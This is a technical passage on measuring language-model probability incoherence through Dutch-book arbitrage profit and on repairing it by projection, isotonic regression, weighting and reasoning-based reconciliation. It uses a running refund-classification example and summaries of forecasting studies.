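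Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* uses this theorem to measure incoherence by the arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit staked that someone can guarantee by betting against the model.

For the original refund message, the bettor sells the model a third of a unit each of "full", "partial" and "none". The model pays (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.51) / 3 = 0.477 for the three bets. Exactly one of them wins, so the bettor always pays back a third of a unit, or 0.333. The guaranteed profit is

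(1.43 − 1) / 3 = 0.143

Other bets exploit the other errors but guarantee a smaller profit. Selling half a unit each of "refund" and "no refund" guarantees 0.06 / 2 = 0.03, and selling half a unit of "full" while buying half a unit of "refund" guarantees 0.07 / 2 = 0.035.

For larger sets, a computer can find the best bets. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of claim *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the claim is true in case *j* and 0 if it is false. The stake *b*ᵢ is positive for buying and negative for selling. The program then has this task:

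maximise *t*, subject to

Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *t* for every possible case *j*

Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

The first condition makes *t* the profit in the worst case. The second limits the total stake, since otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The one for the shop has four stakes and three cases.

The arbitrage profit has a second meaning that has nothing to do with bets. It is the smallest number *d* for which the shop could make the probabilities coherent without changing any of them by more than *d*. For the refund message, this coherent set shows that 0.143 is enough:

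| Question | Stated | Coherent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 0.55 | 0.633 | +0.083 |
| Full refund | 0.62 | 0.477 | −0.143 |
| Partial refund | 0.30 | 0.157 | −0.143 |
| No refund | 0.51 | 0.367 | −0.143 |

To see why the two numbers are equal, suppose the coherent probabilities were the true ones. No price would then be wrong by more than 0.143, so a bettor staking one unit in total could gain at most 0.143 on average. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so no bets can guarantee more than 0.143. Selling the three thirds achieves this maximum. No coherent set can be closer to the stated numbers, because by the same argument it would cap the guaranteed profit below the 0.143 these bets guarantee. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that the two numbers are equal for any set of stated probabilities.

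De Finetti's theorem follows from this, because the profit is zero if the probabilities are already coherent and nothing has to change, and positive if at least one number has to change. The coherent set in the table proves the distance from coherence, but it is not necessarily the best repair. Projection is the usual method for finding that.

Conditional questions fit into the program as bets that are called off if the condition is false. For example, a bet on "full, given a refund request" returns the stake if the customer does not request a refund. Zero profit still means coherence, but the profit no longer equals the largest change to a stated probability.

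Adding a question to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so models should be compared on the same questions. Only the worst conflict counts, so if the shop joins two unrelated sets with profits of 0.02 and 0.10, the combined profit is 0.10. For a long questionnaire, the profit should therefore be reported separately for each group of related questions.

### How incoherent recent models are

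Andrews and Sarkar measured the arbitrage profit on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), using the same 14 questions about the next day's return as in their grouping test. When GPT-OSS-120B answered one question at a time, the profit averaged 0.0021. It was at least 0.001 on 48 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6.

Fourteen other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same questions. Andrews and Sarkar also computed each model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between its stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better.

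| | Lowest | Highest | Pairs of models that clearly differ, out of 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average arbitrage profit | 0.002 | 0.199 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 | 32 |

Profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar had chosen for their detailed tests because it looked coherent in early trials. It was highest for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that making the model's probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

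Profits differed by a factor of almost 100, while Brier scores hardly differed. Much of this is probably because the next day's return is nearly unpredictable. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who gave each of the 14 events its probability under that distribution would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. A model can do little better than that, but its probabilities can still be very incoherent. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could improve their Brier scores.

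Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical relations among them. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about joint events, such as a small rise in one stock and a large fall in the other, which raised the average profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about single events and four about joint events. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to sum to its probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different single event, so no such sum applied. The profit was higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days of the same stock.

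The model answered each question separately in both kinds of set, but the linked sets had one more equation to violate, so the result doesn't mean that it found the linked questions harder. A programmer will likewise find more incoherence in a set with many relations than in one with few.

The profit also depended on what the prompt contained. Including a count of how many past returns fell in each range lowered it. Telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply judgment raised it considerably, perhaps because the model counted or adjusted differently for each question. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

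Irrelevant remarks had some of the largest effects. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, adding the same note to all 14 questions each time. Most of the notes increased incoherence, even one that mentioned having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such details could raise the profit about tenfold.

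The gut feeling may have acted as an anchor. If each answer moves a tenth of the way toward 0.70, a claim and its denial that both started at 0.50 rise to 0.52 each, and they sum to 1.04 instead of 1. The shop should measure incoherence on real customer messages, which are full of moods, guesses and stray numbers, because tidy test messages could make the model look more coherent than it is.

These profits can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for one-day returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and found profits between 0.007 and 0.008. The results on question structure, prompts and remarks, like those on grouping, come from GPT-OSS-120B alone.

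### An earlier measure with changing prices

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also measured incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but for one rule at a time. Instead of limiting the stake, they assumed a market that raises the price of a bet as the bettor buys more. For a claim with probability *p* and its denial with probability *q*, the profit is

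−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.50 for a claim and 0.60 for its denial miss the complement rule by 0.10, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. The linear program would treat the two pairs alike, but this measure gives a profit of 0.01 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The difference makes sense because the second pair implies both an 11% and a 1% chance that the claim is false.

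The second measure in the study, the frequentist one, compares the residual with the noise of an imaginary forecaster who runs 400 random simulations and counts how often each event occurs. For a complement it is

|*p* + *q* − 1| / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + 0.001)

Paleka and colleagues count a value above 0.129 as a failure, because noise alone would exceed it only about 1% of the time. For the profit measure, they set the limit at 0.01, so that 0.50 and 0.60 just fail. The shop's original message gives these results:

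| Rule | Profit (limit 0.01) | Frequentist measure (limit 0.129) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Refund" and "no refund" sum to 1 | 0.004 | 0.085 |
| "Full" is at most "refund" | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| "Full" and "partial" sum to "refund" | 0.101 | 0.444 |

Both rules for pairs pass, and only the rule for three answers reveals the problem.

On prediction-market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, exceeded the profit limit on 58% of complements and 27% of implications. Across the models, lower incoherence often went with better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for the product rule, at 0.92 on the market questions, but it was negative for complements on questions about news events, at −0.36.

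The study also includes ArbitrageForecaster, a method meant to correct forecasts. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks the model all of them. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the most against the model's stated ones, and returns the new probability for the original question. If the model gave 0.55 for "refund" and 0.51 for "no refund", ArbitrageForecaster would return 0.52 for "refund".

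The method corrects one question at a time, so the results can still be incoherent. Suppose three wordings of a question get probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Correcting the first wording with the second gives it about 0.55, and correcting the second with the third gives it about 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the correction, using the corrected forecasts from each round as input for the next.

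| GPT-4o-mini on news questions | No correction | Four rounds on complements | Four rounds on paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements that fail | 43% | 9% | 44% |
| Paraphrases that fail | 27% | 17% | 3% |
| Conjunctions that fail | 20% | 65% | 12% |
| Average profit over all ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 |

Correcting for complements made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. Correcting for paraphrases did somewhat better, but accuracy did not reliably improve across the versions tested. Using all ten rules would take 49 model calls per question. Four nested rounds would take almost 6 million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

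### Setting a tolerance

No real model is exactly coherent, so the shop has to decide how much incoherence to ignore. Rounding sets the minimum, since reporting two decimals can change each probability by up to 0.005. The arbitrage profit is the smallest maximum change needed to make the probabilities coherent, so rounding alone can't push it above 0.005. Residuals add up the rounding errors, so the residual for a partition with three answers can reach 0.015. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimals, which limited rounding's effect on the profit to 0.00005. Even their most coherent model had an average profit about 40 times as high.

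The observed violation also includes variation between identical runs. Li and colleagues observed a violation of 0.064 for Jev's claims and denials and estimated the noise at 0.013, which leaves 0.051 as the systematic part. This estimate is cautious because the combined error can't exceed the sum of the noise and the systematic error, and is smaller when they partly cancel out, as they sometimes do.

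To set a limit for single messages, the shop can ask every question twice on a few hundred messages and simulate the noise:

1. Take a coherent set of probabilities close to the model's answers.
2. Add to each a randomly chosen difference between two runs, divided by √2 because the difference contains the noise of both runs.
3. Compute the arbitrage profit of the result.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the value that 95% of the profits stay below.

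The differences should come from questions with similar probabilities, because in Zhu and Griffiths's tests, repeated answers near 0.5 varied more than those near 0 or 1.

With the limit in place, the shop should report both the average incoherence and the share of sets that exceed the limit, because the two measures can rank the same checks differently. On the news questions, o1-mini's errors were rarer but larger for complements than for the product rule, with a higher average profit (0.08 against 0.07) but a lower failure rate (52% against 66%). The average can also hide a few very bad sets, and the share doesn't show how far each set exceeds the limit.

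Whether a given amount of incoherence matters also depends on the threshold at which the software acts. If every probability is farther from the threshold than the arbitrage profit, some coherent set of probabilities gives the same yes/no answers. The refund message fails this test because its arbitrage profit is 0.143 and the probabilities of "refund", "full refund" and "no refund" are all within 0.12 of the 0.5 threshold.

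## Repairing incoherent probabilities

Simple arithmetic can repair probabilities that violate a single relation. The shop's four probabilities violate several, and fixing one violation can cause another, so the shop needs a method that fixes them all together.

### Repairing a single relation

The usual way to repair the probabilities of a partition is to divide each one by their total. The shop's probabilities for "full", "partial" and "none" sum to 1.43, so they become 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36. Dividing preserves the ratios, so "full" stays about twice as probable as "partial". Division is impossible if all the probabilities are 0.

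Dividing can also make good forecasts worse. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first option is correct. The Brier score is 0.040. Dividing by the sum, 1.2, gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 and raises the score to 0.056, because most of the reduction falls on the correct option. Subtracting the same amount from each probability gives 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13 and lowers the score to 0.036. If the subtraction would make a probability negative, the program sets it to 0 and takes the rest equally from the others.

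For a claim and its denial, the program can average the claim's probability with one minus the denial's:

P(refund) = (0.55 + (1 − 0.51)) / 2 = 0.52

"No refund" then gets 0.48, so both probabilities fall by 0.03. Dividing each probability by their sum gives almost the same result here, but the two methods can differ a lot. If a claim has a probability of 0.10 and its denial has 0.30, averaging gives the claim 0.40 and dividing gives it 0.25.

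Nested events need a different repair, isotonic regression, which finds the closest numbers in the right order. Suppose a model forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates by each of four deadlines. The probability should never fall from one deadline to the next, but it does:

| Deadline | Stated | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| June | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| September | 0.35 | 0.37 |
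| December | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The program goes down the list, and when a number is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. June and September become 0.40 each. December's 0.31 is lower than 0.40, so all three months get their average, 0.37. If that average had been below March's 0.20, the program would have included March in the average too.

These repairs can undo each other. After averaging, the shop's probabilities are 0.52 for "refund" and 0.48 for "no refund", but "full refund" is still at 0.62, higher than "refund". Setting "full refund" and "refund" to their mean, 0.57, fixes that, but "refund" and "no refund" then sum to 1.05.

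### Projection onto all coherent probabilities

Least-squares projection finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared change. The program starts from the shop's table of possible cases and gives each case an unknown probability. The probability that the answer to a question is yes is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which yes is correct. *Dutch Books for Language Models* uses the same kind of table, but its linear program minimises the largest single change instead of the sum of squares.

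Let *f* and *p* be the repaired probabilities of a full and a partial refund. "Refund" must then be *f* + *p* and "no refund" must be 1 − *f* − *p*, so the total squared change is

(*f* + *p* − 0.55)² + (*f* − 0.62)² + (*p* − 0.30)² + (1 − *f* − *p* − 0.51)²

At the minimum, a small change to *f* or *p* makes no difference to the total. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

3*f* + 2*p* = 1.66

2*f* + 3*p* = 1.34

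Adding the equations gives *f* + *p* = 0.60, and subtracting them gives *f* − *p* = 0.32. The repaired set follows:

| Question | Stated | Divided by the sum | Projected | Change by projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Full refund | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Partial refund | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| No refund | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.11 |

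Dividing by the sum ignores the model's answer to "refund" and computes a new one from "full" and "partial". Projection uses all four answers.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, prove that there is exactly one nearest coherent set, so two programs that project the same numbers must get the same result. The equations above work only if they give no case a negative probability. In general, the program has to add that condition as a constraint, which makes the task a quadratic programming problem that standard software solves quickly.

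### Why projection never worsens the Brier score

Let *q* be the list of stated probabilities, *p* the list of projected ones, and *v* the list of outcomes, with 1 for each claim that turns out true and 0 for the rest. Then |*q* − *v*|² is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which is the Brier score times the number of claims. A dot between two lists means multiplying them claim by claim and adding the results.

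1. The outcome *v* is itself coherent, because it is what someone certain of that outcome would state.
2. A mixture of two coherent sets is coherent. Moving a fraction *t* of the way from *p* to *v* therefore gives another coherent set, *p* + *t*(*v* − *p*).
3. No coherent set is closer to *q* than *p*, so this move can't reduce the distance: |*q* − *p*|² − 2*t*(*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *p*) + *t*²|*v* − *p*|² ≥ |*q* − *p*|². Cancelling |*q* − *p*|² and dividing by *t* leaves 2(*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *p*) ≤ *t*|*v* − *p*|². Since this holds however small *t* is, (*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *p*) can't be positive.
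4. Expanding the squares gives |*q* − *v*|² = |*q* − *p*|² + |*p* − *v*|² − 2(*q* − *p*)·(*v* − *p*). The last term can only add to the total, so |*q* − *v*|² ≥ |*q* − *p*|² + |*p* − *v*|².

The lines from *p* to *q* and from *p* to the outcome *v* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so *q* is farther from *v* than *p* is. Replacing *q* with *p* lowers the Brier score by at least the average squared change in the probabilities. For the refund message, that is (0.05² + 0.16² + 0.16² + 0.11²) / 4, or about 0.0165.

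| What the customer wants | Brier score as stated | Brier score after projection | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full refund | 0.1743 | 0.1578 | 0.0165 |
| Partial refund | 0.3343 | 0.3178 | 0.0165 |
| No refund | 0.2543 | 0.2378 | 0.0165 |

The improvement is the same in every row because only equations determined the repair, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees. With an inequality, the improvement can be larger for some outcomes. If the shop had asked only about "full refund" (0.62) and "refund" (0.55), projection would give both 0.585. The Brier score would improve by 0.001 if the customer wanted a full refund or none, but by 0.036 if the customer wanted a partial one, because the model had then given the false claim a higher probability than the true one.

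*On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits the proof for the Brier score to a 1974 book by Bruno de Finetti. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended it to every continuous scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, using a different measure of distance for each rule. They also proved that every other forecast scores worse than a coherent one in at least one outcome. Logic alone therefore can't improve probabilities that are already coherent. To improve them, the shop needs more information about the customer.

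The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when a claim with probability 0 turns out true. A shop that uses this score should repair its probabilities with the distance that corresponds to it. Hess and Levine show that, for a partition, this repair shifts the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), of every option by the same amount. The shop's "full", "partial" and "none" would become 0.462, 0.184 and 0.354. Least squares can turn a positive probability into 0, but this repair never does.

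Long question sets can have too many cases to list, since 20 unrelated yes/no questions already have over a million. The program can instead enforce only the relations that someone has written down. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that such a partial repair can't worsen the Brier score either. The proof works because the set of probabilities that satisfy the written relations still includes every possible outcome and all mixtures of its members.

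### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers the average error over the whole set of questions, so the error on a single question can still rise. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to A and 0.8 to its denial. Projection lowers both by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7. If A happens, the squared error for A rises from 0.36 to 0.49, while the error for the denial falls from 0.64 to 0.49. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.49, but a user who cares only about A has a worse forecast.

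The same thing happens with the refund message. Projection lowers the probabilities of "full", "partial" and "no refund", and one of these must be true, so the forecast for the true one always gets worse. If the customer wants a full refund, the squared error for "full refund" rises from 0.14 to 0.29. The set as a whole still improves because the other three forecasts get better. A shop that acts on the answer to a single question should therefore test the repair on that question.

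False relations cause errors in repair too. Suppose the shop now counts store credit as a refund, and a customer asks for store credit. The model very accurately gives "refund" 0.90, "full" 0.05, "partial" 0.05 and "no refund" 0.10. If the program still assumes that every refund is full or partial, projection changes these to 0.74, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, and the Brier score worsens from 0.006 to 0.102.

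Repair guarantees little improvement when the probabilities are already nearly coherent. In the test by Li and colleagues, the sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its denial differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Repairing a pair with that error changes each probability by 0.032 and guarantees an improvement of only 0.001.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee more correct yes/no answers. Dragonevskiy repaired the probabilities of a small Qwen model on 206 pairs of questions. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their denials, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for claims paired with paraphrases. Accuracy can fall even though the Brier score over those paraphrase pairs can't have worsened. For example, a model might give a false claim a probability of 0.45 in one wording and 0.65 in another. Projection gives 0.55 for both, so at a threshold of 0.5 the first answer changes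 from correct to wrong.

### Choosing the most probable complete case

The repaired refund numbers are 0.60, 0.46, 0.14 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is yes to "refund" and no to the other three questions, which again describes a refund that is neither full nor partial. Before the repair, "full refund" and "no refund" both passed the threshold. Dies and colleagues warn that even a small adjustment to probabilities can change a result that depends on a threshold.

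To avoid the contradiction, the software can choose the most probable complete case and take all its answers from that case. Here "full refund" has a probability of 0.46, "no refund" 0.40 and "partial refund" 0.14, so the answers are yes, yes, no and no. If the repaired probabilities are right, this method gives 1.48 wrong answers on average, compared with 1.40 for the threshold. But it has a 0.46 probability of getting all four answers right, while the threshold's answers can't all be right because they contradict each other.

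The most probable label can lie outside the most probable broad category. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* gives an invented example in which two categories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best label in the larger category has a probability of 0.51 given that category, and the best label in the smaller one has 0.90. Multiplying gives 0.28 and 0.41, so the most probable label belongs to the less probable category. Software that picks the category first would miss it. Picking the category first may still be the right policy for a shop if confusing full with partial refunds is easy to fix and wrongly refusing a refund is not.

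The repaired probabilities don't always determine which combination of answers is most probable. Suppose "full refund" and "angry" each have a probability of 0.60, and the shop hasn't asked the model about the combination. The probability that both are true could be anything from 0.20 to 0.60. If it is 0.60, the most probable customer is angry and wants a full refund. If it is 0.20, the two most probable cases are an angry customer who doesn't want a full refund and a customer who wants one but isn't angry, at 0.40 each. The shop can find out which combination is most probable by asking the model one multiple-choice question about all four.

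### Giving reliable answers more weight

Plain projection treats all the answers as equally reliable. If some deserve more trust, the program can multiply each squared change by a weight *w*, so that it prefers to change the answers with low weights. For a claim with probability *q*₁ and its denial with probability *q*₂, the result is

P(claim) = (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂(1 − *q*₂)) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

If "refund" has three times the weight of "no refund", the claim gets 0.535 instead of 0.52. If the shop projects all four refund numbers but gives "no refund" zero weight because its model handles negation badly, it gets 0.67, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.33. "Full refund" then leads "no refund" by 0.17 instead of 0.06. Rewordings of one question should share a single weight.

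The guarantee now applies to the Brier score weighted the same way, so the unweighted score can get worse. The shop should try a few sets of weights on labelled messages, then check the best set on other labelled messages.

When each probability is the share of yes answers over repeated runs, its weight can be the number of runs. Hess and Levine show how to use these weights to find the coherent probabilities that make the observed counts most likely. Suppose a chat model answers yes to "refund" in 55 of 100 runs and no to "no refund" in 10 of 20. The best estimate for "refund" is then 65 out of 120, or 0.54. This calculation accounts only for random variation, so if the model systematically misreads a question, more runs shouldn't give that question more weight.

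The right weights depend on the model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* tested Jev and another decision model, Laya, on 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant, using 150 narrow labels grouped into ten broad categories. Each model chose directly among the narrow labels. The study also calculated each narrow label's probability a second way, by multiplying the probability of its category by the label's probability within that category.

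| Model | Right when choosing directly | Right when rebuilt through categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% |

Two other collections showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. A repair that trusted both sources equally would pull Jev's better answers toward its worse ones. For example, one request was for help paying an electricity bill. When Jev chose a label directly, it gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. But when it chose a broad category, it favored "utility" and gave 0 to "banking", which contains that label, so the rebuilt answer was "calculator". For Jev, it would be safer to keep the direct probabilities and add them up to get the category probabilities, although the study did not test this.

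### Using the forecaster's reasoning

Fixed weights can't help if the better answer varies from case to case. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, projection has made the correct first forecast worse, though the pair as a whole is closer to the truth. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a repair should consider the reasons behind each forecast.

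Yuan and colleagues' method has three stages. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: its negation, alternatives that form a partition with it, and a chain of narrower and broader events. Another model screens these questions. Yuan and colleagues checked by hand 50 of the approved groups for each kind of relation and found no errors.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then searches the web and forecasts each question separately. It returns a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. The search excludes prediction markets and anything published after the question, so the model can't look up the outcome.

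In the last stage, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads all the questions in a group with their probabilities and reasoning, and gives a new probability for each. Its training minimised the Brier score, the violations of the relations, and the squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, weighted almost equally. The Brier score covered only the original questions, because the generated ones had no recorded outcomes.

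The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, published between May and July 2026, after both models were released. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement. Violations fell by 89% for denials, 90% for partitions and 83% for nested events. The table compares this method with alternatives and with versions of it that each lack one ingredient. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's separate forecasts.

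| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the training penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
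| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reasoning clearly matters for accuracy, since without it the method does no better than projection. The related questions and the penalty seem to matter mainly for coherence. Removing either one barely changed the Brier score, and the differences were far from statistically significant. The full method's lead over ten-run averaging was not significant either (*p* = 0.21). Averaging is much simpler, so a user who wants only accuracy could start there, but the full method is better for someone who also needs coherence.

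Projection improved the Brier score by less, and even that improvement wasn't guaranteed, because projection's guarantee covers the whole group of questions and the test scored only the original ones. When GPT-5.1 was told to make the probabilities satisfy every relation, it did, but its forecasts got worse, so the way probabilities are made coherent matters. In that test, GPT-5.1 received the questions and probabilities without the earlier reasoning.

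Forecasts were again less accurate for denials than for the original questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.176 on the generated denials and 0.152 on the originals, although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. The full method improved the forecasts for the denials by 20%.

The method handles only three kinds of relation, and someone or something has to supply them. Each question belongs to a group of about seven on average, so the system makes about seven forecasts with web searches instead of one. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from reconciling large numbers of related forecasts. The results come from one forecaster and one benchmark. The new probabilities are only nearly coherent, so a user who needs exact sums still has to project them. The shop could not use the method with Jev because Jev writes no reasoning.

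### Recovering probabilities from internal representations

A model's internal representations of probabilities might be more coherent than the probabilities it states. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemma-2-9b with questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. Each of the 1,728 training questions came with its complement, such as the probability of rolling a number other than 5.

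For each question they took the long list of numbers that the model computes just before it produces its answer. They trained a small network to compress this list into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. The network also had to rebuild the list for the complementary question after a single change, which was to flip the sign of the first of the ten numbers, *z*. This pushes *z* to behave like log-odds, which also change sign when a claim becomes its denial. The recovered probability is

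*e*^*z* / (1 + *e*^*z*)

Flipping the sign of *z* turns this into one minus itself. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

| Probabilities on 480 new questions | Average error in the sum | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then divided by the sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from the representations | 0.038 | 0.101 |

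The recovered probabilities are more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Their sums still differ slightly from 1 because the network processes a question and its complement separately, and nothing forces the two values of *z* to be exact opposites. As a repair, the method is worse than dividing each probability by the sum, which needs no training or access to the model's internals. Averaging each claim's probability with one minus the probability of its denial would have been better still. It makes every pair coherent and can't increase the mean squared error, because the true probabilities are coherent.

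The result is more interesting as evidence about the model, because *z* tracked the true probabilities although the network was never given them. Without the sign-flipping step, the network found no number that behaved like a probability, and the error in the sum rose to 0.346. The experiment covers only dice and complements. Zhu and colleagues also tested putting each question and its complement in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering, which improved both coherence and accuracy.

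### Keeping the original numbers

As with yes/no answers, the program should save the original probabilities along with the repaired ones. The shop will need the originals if it corrects a relation, chooses new weights or recalibrates the model. Recalibration should come before projection, because recalibrating coherent probabilities can make them incoherent again.

Even tiny repairs belong in the log. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* divided the answers to choice questions by their sums, because rounding had left 1,303 of Jev's 36,000 answers slightly off, by at most 0.01, and it kept the original responses. For the refund message, the log could contain the following:

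| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Stated probabilities | 0.55, 0.62, 0.30, 0.51 |
| Projected probabilities | 0.60, 0.46, 0.14, 0.40 |
| Arbitrage profit before the repair | 0.143 |
| Largest change | 0.16 ("full refund" and "partial refund") |
| Two most probable cases | Full refund 0.46, no refund 0.40 |
| Action | Sent to a person |

The log should also record the versions of the model, the questions, the relations and the weights, so that the shop can reproduce the repair. A person should read this message because the two leading cases are only 0.06 apart and the repair moved them by 0.16 and 0.11, so different weights could easily change which case comes first.

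Averaging the signed changes for each question will reveal systematic errors. If projection lowers the probability of "no refund" by 0.10 on average over a thousand messages, the model probably overestimates that claim, or one of the logical relations is wrong. A person can read a sample of those messages to find out which.

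## What consistency shows about correctness

Any repaired set of answers is consistent, so the shop can't use consistency to judge whether the repair was right. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but answers that don't contradict each other may all be right or may all describe the same wrong customer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

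How strongly the absence of contradictions suggests that answers are correct depends on the kinds of errors the model makes. In the invented pilot, the model contradicted itself less often when the shop asked its questions together than when it asked them separately. But among messages without a contradiction, 10 of 48 (21%) had wrong answers when the questions were asked together, compared with 2 of 29 (7%) when they were asked separately.

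### The smallest error that a disagreement proves

When two probabilities disagree, the shop can work out a minimum for their error. Suppose a model gives *p* and *p*′ for the same event, and the correct probability, meaning the one that the information in the message supports, is *q*. The distance from *p* to *p*′ can't be greater than the distance from *p* to *q* plus the distance from *q* to *p*′:

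|*p* − *q*| + |*p*′ − *q*| ≥ |*p* − *p*′|

Dividing by 2 shows that the average error is at least half the gap. For the refund message, the model gave "refund" a probability of 0.55 directly, but its 0.51 for "no refund" implies 0.49 for "refund". The gap is 0.06, so the two numbers are wrong by at least 0.03 on average, whatever *q* is.

The same reasoning works for larger sets. The probabilities of "full", "partial" and "none" sum to 1.43 instead of 1, so their average error is at least 0.43 / 3, or 0.143, which equals the message's arbitrage profit. In any set, at least one probability is wrong by at least the arbitrage profit, because the correct probabilities are coherent and every coherent set differs from the model's by at least that much in at least one probability.

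The true error can be much larger. For two probabilities of one event,

average error = half the gap + distance from *q* to the nearer probability

where the last term is zero if *q* lies between the two. If the correct probability of "refund" were 0.90, the errors would be 0.35 and 0.41. Their average is 0.38, of which the disagreement proves only 0.03. When two answers agree exactly, the proven minimum is zero.

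### A benchmark with known probabilities

Nobody knows the correct probability for a real customer's message, so it is hard to measure how much error goes unnoticed. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, got around this by building 1,000 small artificial worlds in which they could calculate it. In one world there are four types of object, with 67, 85, 9 and 79 of each. A sensor gives a certain reading for these types with probabilities of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each count by its probability gives 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which add up to 158.5. After that reading, the probability that a randomly chosen object is of one of the first two types is

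(33.5 + 76.5) / 158.5 = 0.694

The model receives all the counts and sensor probabilities. Jev answered 0.84 to a yes/no question about this event and 0.97 to a two-option choice question. These answers differ by 0.13, so their average error must be at least 0.065. The actual average error was 0.211.

The format can also change what software does. In the benchmark, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for passing the case on, so the software answers only if one option has a probability of at least 0.90. With Jev's 0.84 it passes the case on. With 0.97 it answers yes, and its average penalty is 0.306 because the event fails to occur 30.6% of the time. Across the 1,000 worlds, switching format changed the action on 32.8% of pairs for Jev, always between answering and passing the case on. Random variation can't explain much of this, since Jev's probabilities differed by 0.194 on average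 between formats but by only 0.019 between identical requests.

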